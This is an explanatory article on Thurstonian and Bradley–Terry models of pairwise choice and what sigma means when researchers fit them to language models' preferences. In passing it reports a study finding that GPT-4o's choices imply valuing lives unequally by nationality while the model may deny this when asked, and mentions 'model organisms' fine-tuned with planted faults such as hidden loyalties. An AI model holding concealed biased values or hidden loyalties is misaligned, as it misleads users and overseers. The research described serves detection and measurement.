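# Thurstonian models of pairwise choice and the meaning of sigma in measurements of AI model preferences

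## What is recorded when a language model chooses between two options?

A Thurstonian model of pairwise choice is a statistical model that turns many choices between two options at a time into positions on a single scale. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone published it in 1927 to describe human judgments. In the past two years researchers have applied it to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. They ask a language model which of two things it prefers, repeat the question many times, and fit the Thurstonian model to the answers. The fit gives every option a utility, written μ, which is its average position on the scale. Answers rarely agree perfectly with any such scale, and the fit treats the disagreement as random variation whose size is sigma, written σ. (The word "model" does double duty in this field. The language model does the choosing, and the Thurstonian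 model is the statistician's description of the choices.)

Much of the interest comes from worry about unwanted values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the method to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, and calculated from its choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked directly, so the pattern appears only across many comparisons. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found that all 20 language models they tested tend to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

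Other researchers use the same measurements to look for damage from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. Safety researchers use fine-tuning to build "model organisms", models with a deliberately planted fault, such as a hidden loyalty, on which they can practise detection. For the informal research note *your model organisms might be fried*, a team at Arcadia Alignment measured a set of these and found that most had much less coherent preferences than the models they came from. One commenter thought this measure might reflect something real but called the rest of the evidence of damage quite weak. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) supports the team's view using repeated samples of models' answers to open-ended questions. Narrowly fine-tuned models contradicted themselves far more than leading commercial ones.

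Preferences are also relevant to welfare, because on some philosophical theories a being's interests count morally only if it has desires, or inner states that rate things as good or bad. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used pairwise choices to search for such states inside two language models. They state that their experiments do not test for consciousness or welfare.

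### Two ways of asking

The basic instrument is the forced choice, a prompt that describes two options and requires the model to pick one, without allowing "neither" or "it depends" as an answer.

Mazeika and colleagues present a language model with two options, labelled A and B, as observations about the state of the world. They ask which implied state the model would prefer and request only the letter as a reply. They put this question to 23 language models, using pairs from a set of 500 briefly described outcomes. Some outcomes are small and personal (receiving a kayak), and some are global (poverty rates falling by 10%). Others would be odd to offer to software, such as a job as a fry cook at McDonald's.

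The 2026 research post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* used a different question on Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model whose internals anyone can inspect. Gemma was given two tasks and had to choose one and complete it, starting its reply with "Task A:" or "Task B:". The 10,000 tasks came from five collections, which included real user queries, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Gemma strongly favoured mathematics and fiction and strongly avoided the harmful requests.

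Economists would distinguish between stated preferences, which are what a chooser says is better, and revealed preferences, which are what it does when it has to act on the choice. The state-of-the-world question measures stated preferences, because the language model's answer doesn't bring about the option it picks. With the task question, the language model has to spend the rest of its reply on the task it picks, so its choice is a revealed preference. In all three of Wang and colleagues' choice experiments, the language model must carry out what it picks, much as economists pay experimental subjects according to their choices. For one set of long professional tasks, Wang and colleagues cut the output off after 300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word) to save money, but the language model didn't know this when it chose.

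Papers use the labels "stated" and "revealed" differently, so readers need to check what happened after the language model answered with a letter. Gu, Wang and Han, in *Alignment Revisited* (2025), use "stated" for the general principles that a language model endorses and "revealed" for its decisions in concrete scenarios. Wang and colleagues reject that usage because, they argue, it is implausible that a language model given a hypothetical trolley problem thought it was actually facing that choice. Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly one of stated preferences, but call the same letter answers "revealed" in an appendix.

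A language model's forced choices may not predict its behavior in other tasks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) starts from utilities fitted to choices between outcomes, then offers those outcomes as prizes. The prompt describes a writing competition and promises that a sponsor will fund a given outcome if the model's piece wins. The subtitle, which mentions a "utility-behavior gap", suggests that the model did not write better when the prize was an outcome with high utility.

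Even choices with consequences may not show what a model likes. A commenter on the Gemma post suggested that selecting a task may be no different in kind from any other continuation of a text. If so, the choice shows which task was likely to come next, not whether the model likes it. Wang and colleagues avoid this dispute by using "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, whatever the cause, and fitting a Thurstonian model requires nothing more.

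### From letters to a choice proportion

When a language model is asked once to choose between two options, the record is a single letter. In most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues ask each prompt ten times. They also swap the order of the two options and pool the counts. An option's choice proportion is the share of trials in which the model picks it. In an invented example, a model chooses between a kayak and a large cloud storage account ten times and picks the kayak seven times, so the kayak's choice proportion is 0.7.

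A language model can give different answers to the same question because text generation normally includes a random draw. As *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) explains, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the next token is drawn according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the spread of the draw. When the temperature is near zero, the token with the highest score is chosen practically every time, and at very high temperatures all tokens become equally likely.

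If the score for the letter A exceeds the score for B by about 0.85, and no other token has any real chance, the language model answers A 70% of the time at temperature 1, about 84% at temperature 0.5 and about 60% at temperature 2 (own calculation from Buchanan and Foster's formula). The language model and its scores are the same at all three temperatures.

When researchers can inspect a language model's scores, they can record the probability of each option directly instead of sampling an answer. *Social Priors* (2026) does this with a prompt similar to the Gemma one, taking the probabilities of the two letters at the first token of the reply. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also uses next-token probabilities to compare checkpoints, which are versions of a language model saved at different points in its training. For commercial systems with hidden internals, Buchanan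 and Foster sample answers repeatedly, as one would with human subjects.

Of the two kinds of record, only counts carry sampling error. A chooser that flips a fair coin will produce a split of 7 to 3, or one more lopsided, in about a third of all batches of ten (own calculation), so one such split is weak evidence of a preference. The method still works because the fit pools many pairs. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* used each task in only about 15 comparisons, yet three repetitions of the whole measurement with different random seeds gave utilities that correlated with the original ones at r = 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

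Some replies do not fit the required format. When the same pipeline ran on GPT-OSS-120B, a larger language model from OpenAI, roughly 35% of cases involving harmful requests ended in refusals, and the post's author suspects that these distorted the utilities for such tasks. Indifference is harder to detect, because the record shows a choice whether or not the model has a clear preference. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* points out that a language model with no clear preference between nations still has to name one when the question demands it, so weak cues, such as surface associations with a country's name, may decide the answer.

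Some answer formats let the model reply without choosing either option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) puts moral dilemmas to language models and allows "Equal" and "Depends" as well as the two actions. It leaves those replies out of the rankings and reports their frequency separately. *Social Priors* lets the model opt out and gives that response a fixed utility of zero. Under rules like these, a pair that would split about 5 to 5 in a forced choice might produce few choices of either option, or none.

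### The elicitation setting

Answer format is one part of how the question is asked, which may be called the elicitation setting. The other parts are the wording, the order of the options, their labels, the sampling temperature, and the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the question. An option's position alone can sway an answer, so researchers usually randomise the order or run both orders.

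Mazeika and colleagues tested how much other details of the setting affect the utilities fitted to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue, and placed the question inside long software-engineering logs. The fitted utilities correlated highly throughout. Across temperatures the correlation stayed above 0.99, and the number of samples per prompt made more difference than temperature did.

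That is good evidence that the ranking survives superficial changes, at least in those two language models. It is weaker evidence about sigma than it looks, because a correlation does not depend on the unit of the scale. Multiplying every utility in one setting by three leaves the correlation with the other setting unchanged. Two settings can therefore produce almost the same ranking even if one gives many splits of 7 to 3 and the other gives mostly 10 to 0.

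Buchanan and Foster tested twelve language models on financial assets, each with an expected return and a level of risk. The models ranked the assets consistently and preferred assets that obviously dominated others. But moving an option to another place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a plainly inferior third asset could change the strength of preference between the original two. The rankings were more stable than the strengths of preference, and the instability appeared only when the options were close.

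System prompts can overturn a model's ranking of the options. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, one group of system prompts expressed a passion for, or a dislike of, a topic such as cheese or gardening. Utilities fitted under these prompts barely correlated with the default ones (r = 0.11). Gilg and colleagues also gave Gemma an "evil" persona, whose utilities correlated slightly negatively with those of the ordinary assistant. A choice proportion therefore describes a language model in a particular setting, and a paper that reports the proportion without the setting is incomplete.

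### Utility with a random part

To turn choice proportions into a scale, researchers need to explain how a chooser with a definite preference could still choose inconsistently. Utility alone can't explain this, because if the kayak had a higher utility than the storage account, a chooser that always took the better option would pick the kayak ten times out of ten.

A random utility model allows the choice between the same two options to vary. Each option has an average position on the scale, but its position shifts slightly at random each time a choice is made, and the chooser takes whichever option is higher at that moment. Suppose the kayak's average position is somewhat above the storage account's. The chooser will take the kayak in most trials, but will take the storage account when the random shifts put it higher. If this happens in three trials out of ten, the count is 7 to 3. Options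 further apart would tend to give 9 to 1 or 10 to 0, and options with the same average position would tend to give about 5 to 5. The Thurstonian version assumes that the shifts follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and a formula then links the distance between two options on the scale to the probability of choosing each one.

The random pushes are an assumption about something nobody observes in people, but in one narrow sense they describe how a language model's software works. Buchanan and Foster show that drawing a token at a given temperature is mathematically the same as adding independent random noise, scaled by the temperature, to every token's score and taking the token with the highest total. This noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided, unlike the symmetric normal distribution. The equivalence is exact, but it concerns the scores of the letters A and B in one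 particular prompt. It does not establish that the kayak has a fixed utility, disturbed by the same noise, in every prompt that mentions it.

Suppose a language model chooses between a kayak and another option ten times and picks the kayak seven times. The three other choices could come entirely from random sampling of the answer token, with scores that never changed between trials. The model might also pick the kayak all five times when it is listed first and only twice in five when it is listed second, so that much of the apparent randomness is an effect of position. Or the trials might have used several wordings, each of which produces the same answer every time. The count is the same in each case, and a Thurstonian model fitted only to the count has to treat the three as noise of size sigma.

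## How does Thurstone's Case V turn choices into a scale?

A split of 7 to 3 shows which option a chooser tends to take, but a scale also needs the distance between the two options. The law of comparative judgment converts the proportion into a distance. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, used handwriting as one of his examples. Someone who compares the same two specimens several times will not always prefer the same one, and he concluded that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate. He therefore gave each specimen a distribution of perceived excellence instead of a single value. He called the standard deviation of that distribution the specimen's discriminal dispersion and wrote it σ, which is the sigma in today's fits to language models' choices.

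### The law of comparative judgment

For two options, the law is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the options' positions on the scale, which papers now write as the utilities μ₁ and μ₂. The two sigmas are the options' discriminal dispersions, and r is the correlation between the options' random shifts within a single choice. The term x₁₂ is the normal score of the choice proportion, the point on the standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with that proportion of the curve's area to its left. The normal score is 0 for a proportion of 0.5, about 0.5 for 0.69, about 1 for 0.84, and negative for proportions below 0.5.

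Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, derive the law from two normal variables. Let option 1's value at the moment of choice be normal with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and option 2's value normal with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. The chooser takes option 1 whenever its momentary value is the higher one, which is the same as saying that the difference between the two values is above zero. That difference is also normal (if the two values are jointly normal, to be exact). Its mean is μ₁ − μ₂, and its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂. A normal variable with mean m and standard deviation d exceeds zero with probability Φ(m/d), where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. So

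P(1 over 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂))

Reading Φ backwards turns the probability into the normal score x₁₂. Multiplying both sides by the square root then gives Thurstone's equation.

Thurstone saw two everyday reasons for the correlation r. A judge in a generous mood finds both specimens better than usual, which makes r positive. A judge who finds one specimen unusually fine may mark the other down by contrast, which makes r negative. A positive correlation reduces the noise in the comparison, because shifts that raise both options together do not affect which one is ahead. If both sigmas are 1 and the choice proportion is 0.69, the law gives a separation of 0.50 when r is 0.5, 0.71 when r is 0, and 0.87 when r is −0.5 (own calculation).

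Thurstone called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct" and defined it as the spacing of the options that makes the distributions of perceived excellence normal. The normal curve is therefore part of his definition rather than a discovery. The definition can still be tested, because the spacing that makes one option's distribution normal must also make its neighbours' distributions normal. He reported that the normal curve agrees very closely with observed proportions, while a rectangular distribution leads to gross discrepancies. R Documentation's *Thurstone Case V scaling*, the manual page for a routine that fits such scales, gives a different reason for the normal curve: if each judgment is the sum of many independent inputs, the total will be roughly normal.

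### The five cases

The full law cannot be solved for a whole set of options. If every pair has its own r, each choice proportion adds an equation but also a new unknown, and the unknowns always outnumber the equations. Thurstone distinguished five cases by the assumptions the researcher is willing to make.

| Case | Who chooses | Correlation r | Sigmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One person, many times per pair | The same for every pair | Each option has its own |
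| II | A group, each member once per pair | The same for every pair | Each option has its own |
| III | Either | Zero | Each option has its own |
| IV | Either | Zero | Nearly equal |
| V | Either | Zero | Equal |

In Case I, n options have n positions and n sigmas. The researcher can set one option's position to zero and use its sigma as the unit, which leaves 2n − 1 unknowns including r. The n options form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each giving one proportion, so the researcher needs at least five options, which give ten proportions for nine unknowns. Case II applies the same equation to a group of people and adds the assumption that impressions are normally distributed across its members. Thurstone thought this assumption was safe unless prejudices split the group. Case III sets r to zero, which reduces the minimum to four options.

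Case IV was meant to make hand calculation easier. When two sigmas are close, √(σ₁² + σ₂²) nearly equals 0.707(σ₁ + σ₂), which makes the equations linear. Even when one sigma is 1.5 times the other, the approximation is only about 2% off (own calculation).

Case V assumes that all options have the same sigma and vary independently. The square root shrinks to σ√2, and the probability that the chooser takes option i over option j is

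P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / (σ√2))

Thurstone recommended Case V for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test. He expected Case IV to be the most useful in future, but Tsukida and Gupta describe Case V as the simplest and most popular simplification of the law.

They also note that Case V requires the correlations to be equal, but not necessarily zero. With a common correlation r, the denominator becomes σ√(2(1 − r)). Independent options with a sigma of about 0.71 therefore produce the same choice probabilities as options with a sigma of 1 whose shifts have a correlation of 0.5 (own calculation).

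Some studies of language models use the more general Case III, which gives every outcome its own sigma. Mazeika and colleagues divide the difference between two outcomes' means by √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)), and *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies their formula to a language model's choices among 144 scenarios. The step from choices to distances is easiest to follow when all the sigmas are equal, and what it means for one option to have a larger sigma than another is a separate question.

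### Three options on one line

Suppose a language model chooses A over B in 69% of trials, B over C in 69%, and A over C in 84%. The normal scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, so the first two add up to the third. Case V requires this because the distance from A to C is the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, and each normal score is a distance divided by the same denominator, σ√2.

The choices can contradict this additivity. A researcher can place two options on a scale to match any proportion except 0 or 1. With three options, the proportions for A over B and B over C fix all the distances, and Case V then predicts how often A will beat C. If the language model had chosen A over C in only 69% of trials, no three positions on a line would have reproduced its choices, although the ranking would still have been A, B, C. Larger sets constrain the fit more. The 144 education scenarios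 have 143 distances between neighbours, and these have to match the proportions for 10,296 pairs.

A single triple is a weak test. With ten trials per pair, sampling error alone typically makes the summed scores differ by about 0.76 from the score they should equal, which is itself only 1.0. With a hundred trials per pair, the typical difference falls to about 0.24 (own calculation). Researchers who ask each question ten times therefore have to pool very many triples.

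Random choices can also fit the model well, so a good fit may be weak evidence of real preferences. An example in R Documentation scales 100 random orderings of five items, and the fit is almost perfect. Random orderings produce proportions near 0.5 for every pair, and a scale can reproduce these by placing all five items at almost the same point. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used a check that random answers would fail. It fitted utilities to some pairs and predicted the choices in others, with accuracy above 85% in all 28 fits. This accuracy tests the order of the options more than the distances between them.

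Multiplying the normal scores by σ√2 gives the utilities. With σ = 1, A lies 0.71 above B and B lies 0.71 above C. If C is at zero, B's utility is 0.71 and A's is 1.41. Putting B at zero instead, with utilities of 0.71, 0 and −0.71 for A, B and C, works equally well because the formula uses only differences. Tsukida and Gupta compare such scales to Fahrenheit and Celsius, where both the zero and the size of a degree are conventions. A is twice as far from C as B is, but it makes no sense to say that A is worth twice as much as B.

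### The unit of the scale

The 1 in σ = 1 was a convention too. Multiply every utility and sigma by the same positive number c, and Case V gives

Φ((cμᵢ − cμⱼ) / (cσ√2)) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / (σ√2))

The c cancels, so with a sigma of 10, the utilities of A, B and C become 14.1, 7.1 and 0, and the predicted proportions are still 69%, 69% and 84%. More data could not distinguish the two versions, because they make the same predictions about any choice the language model could make. For this reason, Li and Xu (2026), who work with a close relative of Case V in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, treat sigma as a fixed constant and do not estimate it alongside the utilities. They add that a researcher who fixes the scale of the utilities in some other way can identify a single value of sigma, but must still interpret it relative to that scale.

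The choices determine only the ratio of utility differences to sigma. Suppose that under a new system prompt the same language model chooses A over B and B over C in 84% of trials, and A over C in about 98%. All the normal scores have doubled. One researcher could report that sigma has halved, and another that sigma is the same and the options are twice as far apart. Both reports fit the choices equally well, so deciding between them requires an anchor, which is an assumption about what stayed the same between the two fits.

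Case III has the same freedom. Choices can show that one option's sigma is twice another's, but not that either is large. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted run from roughly −3 to 3, but readers can't judge how consistent the choices are from that range without the sigmas.

Papers differ in which standard deviation they set to 1. Thurstone used sigma as the unit, so his formula is Φ(Δμ/√2), where Δμ is the difference between the two utilities. Tsukida and Gupta set the standard deviation of the difference to 1, which simplifies the formula to Φ(Δμ) and makes σ = 1/√2, or about 0.71. *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (Raman and Joachims, 2014), which uses the model to grade student projects from classmates' rankings, does the same and states that each project has a variance of ½. For the same choices, Thurstone's convention gives utilities √2 times as large as the other convention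 does.

Image-quality research uses another unit. In *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) set the distance between two images to 1 when observers pick the better one 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty. The standard deviation of the difference is then 1.4826, and sigma is about 1.05.

| Convention | Sigma | A's lead over C in the example | Choice proportion at a utility difference of 1 |
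|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma is 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 76% |
| Standard deviation of the difference is 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 84% |
| A difference of 1 means 75% | 1.05 | 1.48 | 75% |

The symbol σ can refer to different quantities, so it doesn't identify the convention by itself. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (Wang, Pan and Yan, 2025) sets σ = 1, but its σ is the standard deviation of the difference, so sigma in Thurstone's sense is 0.71. Thurstone mistakenly gives the standard deviation of the difference as 0.707σ, but by his own equations it is 1.414σ.

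### Fitting many options at once

In real data the normal scores do not add up exactly, so we have to find the positions that fit them most closely. Thurstone did this by taking the mean of each option's normal scores against all the options, counting the option against itself as 0. A's scores are 0, 0.5 and 1.0, so its mean is 0.5. B's mean is 0 and C's is −0.5. Multiplying these means by σ√2 gives the utilities. Tsukida and Gupta credit the statistician Frederick Mosteller with showing that these means are a least-squares solution, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between observed and fitted normal scores.

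The averages can be calculated even when the choices contradict Case V, as long as no proportion is 0 or 1. If A had beaten C in only 69% of trials, the averages for A, B and C would have been 0.33, 0 and −0.33. These values predict 63% for each neighbouring pair and 75% for A over C, but the language model's choices would have given 69% for all three pairs (own calculation). The fit spreads the contradiction over all three pairs, and someone who sees only the utilities would not notice it.

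Simple averaging also gives every normal score equal weight. Thurstone objected that a proportion of 0.99 and one of 0.55 are not equally reliable. In 100 trials, one extra vote moves a proportion from 0.55 to 0.56 and its normal score from 0.13 to 0.15. At 0.98, one extra vote moves the score from 2.05 to 2.33, and a second makes it infinite. He worked out weights to correct for this. On his reasoning, a trial between evenly matched options gives about nine times as much information about their distance as a trial between options that split 99 to 1 (own calculation).

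Maximum likelihood takes care of the weighting by itself. The researcher proposes a set of utilities, calculates how probable the observed counts would be if those utilities were correct, and searches for the set that makes the counts most probable. If option i won k of its n trials against option j, the pair contributes

Φ(z)ᵏ · (1 − Φ(z))ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with z = (μᵢ − μⱼ) / (σ√2)

and the likelihood is the product over all pairs, apart from a constant. Tsukida and Gupta prove that its logarithm has no false peaks, so a computer can climb to the top from any starting point. With only two options the result is the same as Thurstone's. With more, a pair counts for more if it has more trials, and pairs that nobody asked about simply drop out of the product.

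Neither method gives error bars. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk get them by bootstrapping. They draw new samples of participants at random from the original ones, usually more than 500 times, refit the scale to each sample, and take the middle 95% of the results. The intervals are wider for options further from the reference option, because errors accumulate along the scale. *Empirical formula for creating error bars for the method of paired comparison* gives a simpler formula, derived from simulations, that needs only the number of options and observations.

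### Pairs that always go one way

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models express more confident preferences, so more of their pairs end 10 to 0. A proportion of 1 has an infinite normal score, so Thurstone's averages can't be computed if even one pair ends this way.

Maximum likelihood can still estimate a finite distance between two options when one wins every comparison, as long as other pairs connect them. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk give an example with three images and 30 judgments per pair. Image 2 beats image 1 by 27 to 3, image 3 beats image 2 by 23 to 7, and image 3 beats image 1 by 30 to 0. The first two results have normal scores of 1.28 and 0.73, which together put image 3 about 2.01 above image 1. At that distance, image 3 should win 97.8% of the time, and 30 wins out of 30 would happen in about half of such experiments (own calculation), so the unanimous result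 is consistent with a finite distance.

Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of the scale when one option, or one group of options, wins every comparison with the rest. Suppose B and C split 5 to 5 and A beats each of them 10 to 0. If A's lead corresponds to a normal score of 2, the probability of its 20 wins is 0.63. At a lead of 3 it is 0.97, and at 4 it is 0.999 (own calculation). A larger lead always fits a little better. This example contradicts Tsukida and Gupta's statement that maximum likelihood does not have this problem. Wang, Pan and Yan state the general condition for their own estimator, which matches expected wins to observed wins. A finite estimate requires that, however the options are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

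If a language model follows one ranking without exception, then wherever the ranking is cut, the options above the cut always beat those below it. The choices then show the order of the options but not the distances between them. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore call the method suitable only when the options are close enough for the answers to vary.

Researchers can still get finite numbers by adding information that didn't come from the chooser. One way is to adjust the counts. Changing 10 to 0 into 9.5 to 0.5 gives a normal score of 1.64, and adding one vote to each side gives 1.38. Another way is to use a prior, an advance assumption about how widely the utilities spread, which penalizes large values. Tsukida and Gupta suggest a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, and Raman and Joachims use one with a standard deviation of 3. For two options and a count of 10 to 0, the narrower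 prior puts the options 1.76 apart and the wider one puts them 2.58 apart, both with the Φ(Δμ) convention (own calculation). More generally, Li and Xu note that when one-sided data would let the estimate grow without limit, its size depends mainly on the strength of the penalty.

Leaving out the unanimous pairs also biases the distances. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated 1,000 experiments with known true distances. Plain maximum likelihood overestimated the distances, because a unanimous pair fits better the further apart its options are placed, with no upper limit. Dropping those pairs led to underestimates, and a prior on the distances reduced the bias. This affects sigma, because each distance is a utility difference divided by the noise. Two studies could therefore report different amounts of noise for equally consistent language models just because one penalised large utilities more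 heavily.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

*How AI Systems Think About Education* compared all 10,296 pairs of its scenarios ten times each. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 outcomes, and the same approach would have taken 124,750 pairs and more than a million answers. They instead used earlier answers to choose later questions.

Their procedure begins with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often. They put these pairs to the language model and fit a first Thurstonian model. Then they look for unqueried pairs whose fitted utilities are close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far. They query a batch of these pairs, add the answers to the data, refit the model, and repeat. If too few pairs meet both criteria, they relax the criteria, then fill any remaining places in the batch at random. For the same number of queries, this gave more accurate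 utilities than random sampling.

The gain makes sense because lopsided pairs give little information about distance. But close pairs are also the most likely to produce split votes, so a language model looks less decided on the pairs in such a data set than it would over all possible pairs. Averaging the raw splits would therefore overstate the noise. It is safer to calculate the average from the fitted probabilities of all pairs, including those nobody asked about.

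Mazeika and colleagues also describe an optional last step. When the fitted model gives one option a high probability of winning in a pair they never queried, they can enter that prediction as a "pseudolabel", as if the language model had given that answer, and refit. A pseudolabel that records a win with probability 1 works like another unanimous pair, so it tends to push the options further apart relative to sigma.

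### Bradley–Terry and Elo

Other models keep the idea of a distance on a line and change the curve that turns it into a probability. The best known is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which uses the logistic curve:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)/s))

Here s sets the unit, as σ does in Case V. Bradley–Terry is also a random utility model. Its noise is Gumbel, the same as in token sampling, and the difference between two independent Gumbel variables is logistic. The logistic curve is exactly right for a single prompt with fixed scores and two possible answer letters, where the letters' scores are the utilities and the temperature is s. It may not be right for utilities fitted across many prompts.

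Case V's normal curve and Bradley–Terry's logistic curve are hard to tell apart in practice. After matching their variances, Tsukida and Gupta find the logistic curve slightly steeper in the middle and fatter in the tails. If A beats B and B beats C in 69% of trials, Case V predicts that A will beat C in 84%, and Bradley–Terry predicts 83%. Telling these predictions apart would take about 10,000 trials of A against C. The predictions diverge more at the extremes. If A beats B and B beats C in 90% of trials, Case V predicts that C will beat A about 5 times in 1,000, and Bradley–Terry predicts about 12 (own calculations).

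Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk call the choice between the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models a matter of preference. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) treats them as the probit and logistic versions of one standard type of regression. *Paired comparison model*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, places both in a larger family of models that are based on gamma-distributed variables and differ only in a shape parameter. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) opens with a conference visitor asking the lead author why he would choose Bradley–Terry over Thurstone, then collects the many derivations of the Bradley–Terry formula.

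Elo ratings, familiar from chess, commonly use the logistic curve with a different unit. A player who is D points ahead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On this scale a 69% favourite leads by 139 points and an 84% favourite by 288. The 400 in the formula corresponds to a sigma of about 223 points per player (own calculation). Elo ratings change after each game, while a Thurstonian fit uses all the choices together, but the unit is a convention in both. Replacing 400 with 800 and doubling every rating would leave the Elo predictions unchanged.

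## Does sigma describe the measurement, the option or the chooser?

The Thurstonian model does not specify what causes the random shifts. Economists often treat them as errors in measuring a fixed preference. Thurstone usually treated their size as a property of the option, which can be clear or ambiguous. Some psychologists doubt that a fixed preference exists, and on their view sigma describes real variation in the chooser. Case V gives the same choice probabilities under all three interpretations, so a good fit does not favour any of them.

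### A fixed preference, measured with error

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) examines what follows if people have stable preferences and every way of measuring them is noisy. On this interpretation, sigma is a property of the measurement method, so a clearer question should reduce it and a perfect one would reduce it to zero.

They apply the idea to an old puzzle about lotteries. Experimenters ask people to choose between a safer lottery and a riskier one, and separately ask them to state values that imply a preference between the two. In about 70% to 80% of the experiments that O'Donoghue and colleagues collected, people favoured the safer lottery more often when choosing than when stating values. Earlier researchers often concluded that people have no stable preferences, but construct preferences in each context.

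O'Donoghue and colleagues reply that two noisy methods can give different proportions even when preferences are stable. Their basic model requires only that both methods favour the same lottery more than half the time for a given person. Someone who chooses the safer lottery in 60% of trials and values it more highly in 90% could therefore have a single preference and be noisier when choosing. If that person chose the safer lottery in only 40% of trials, a single preference could not explain both results, because the two methods would favour different lotteries.

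Using only group proportions, they found that 80% to 90% of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences. They then linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations and assumed that preferences and noise both follow normal distributions. This more powerful test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings of the data. They add that a rejection could also mean the assumptions about noise were wrong.

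Measurement error can also differ between the agents who measure. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026), several agents observe the true costs of the same items, each with its own noise level, and more reliable agents have lower noise. Sigma is then a property of the agent, while the costs are fixed and the same for everyone. The comparison with language models is imperfect, because someone could in principle check the agents' estimates against the true costs, but there is no independent record of how much a language model prefers an option.

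### Clear and ambiguous options

In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later called discriminal dispersion useful for describing the "subjective ambiguity or stability" of each stimulus. In his handwriting example, a specimen has a small sigma if judges agree closely on how good it is.

Unequal sigmas undermine an assumption that sounds obvious. If judges prefer B to A exactly as often as they prefer C to B, it seems that the two distances must be equal. Thurstone, in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gave a counterexample in 1927. Let A, B and C have sigmas of 1, 1.5 and 2.25, and let B lie 1 unit above A and C lie 1.5 units above B. The normal score is 1/√(1² + 1.5²) for the lower pair and 1.5/√(1.5² + 2.25²) for the upper pair. Both equal 0.55, so judges prefer the better specimen 71% of the time in each pair, although one distance is half as large again as the other. (The printed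 paper gives the ratio of the distances upside down.)

Equal distances can also produce unequal choice proportions. Suppose B and C both lie 2 units above A, and the sigmas are 1 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. B beats A 92% of the time, C beats A 74% of the time, and B and C split evenly (own calculation, in line with Thurstone's rough figures). Case V can't reproduce this pattern, because it places evenly split options at the same point and so predicts that B and C will beat A equally often. A researcher who used it would see a poor fit and might mistake C's ambiguity for incoherent preferences.

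Vague descriptions could increase sigma for a language model. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their outcomes depend on an unstated baseline. For example, news that cancer has been cured may be worth little to a language model that assumes a cure already exists. They raise this as a problem for comparing different language models. But if one model's assumptions shift from prompt to prompt, the cancer outcome could also have a larger sigma than a plain one such as receiving $10.

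Mazeika and colleagues use Case III and call σ²(o), the square of an outcome's own sigma, its utility variance. Papers often call Case III the Thurstonian model, as *How AI Systems Think About Education* does. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* calls the formula with separate sigmas "Thurstone's model". Wang, Pan and Yan use almost the same name for a model with one common sigma. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses the more specific name "homoskedastic", meaning that all options have the same variance, which makes its model Case V. When the name is unclear, readers can check whether the formula's denominator has one sigma or two.

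Separate sigmas for each option are hard to estimate. By default, Mazeika and colleagues' procedure would query about 9,000 pairs for 500 outcomes, or roughly 36 opponents per outcome, and would have to estimate 500 utilities and 500 sigmas from the answers (own calculation). An option's sigma affects its results only against opponents with a different utility, because two options with equal utilities each win half the time whatever their sigmas are. Since the procedure favours pairs with similar utilities, it collects relatively little information about individual sigmas. The fitted σ(o) of a single outcome is therefore less trustworthy than its fitted utility.

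### Thurstone's test for equal sigmas

In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932), Thurstone proposed a way to decide between Case III and Case V. He gave 250 pupils at a Chicago high school a list of 78 pairs made from thirteen national and ethnic groups. The pupils underlined the group in each pair that they would rather associate with.

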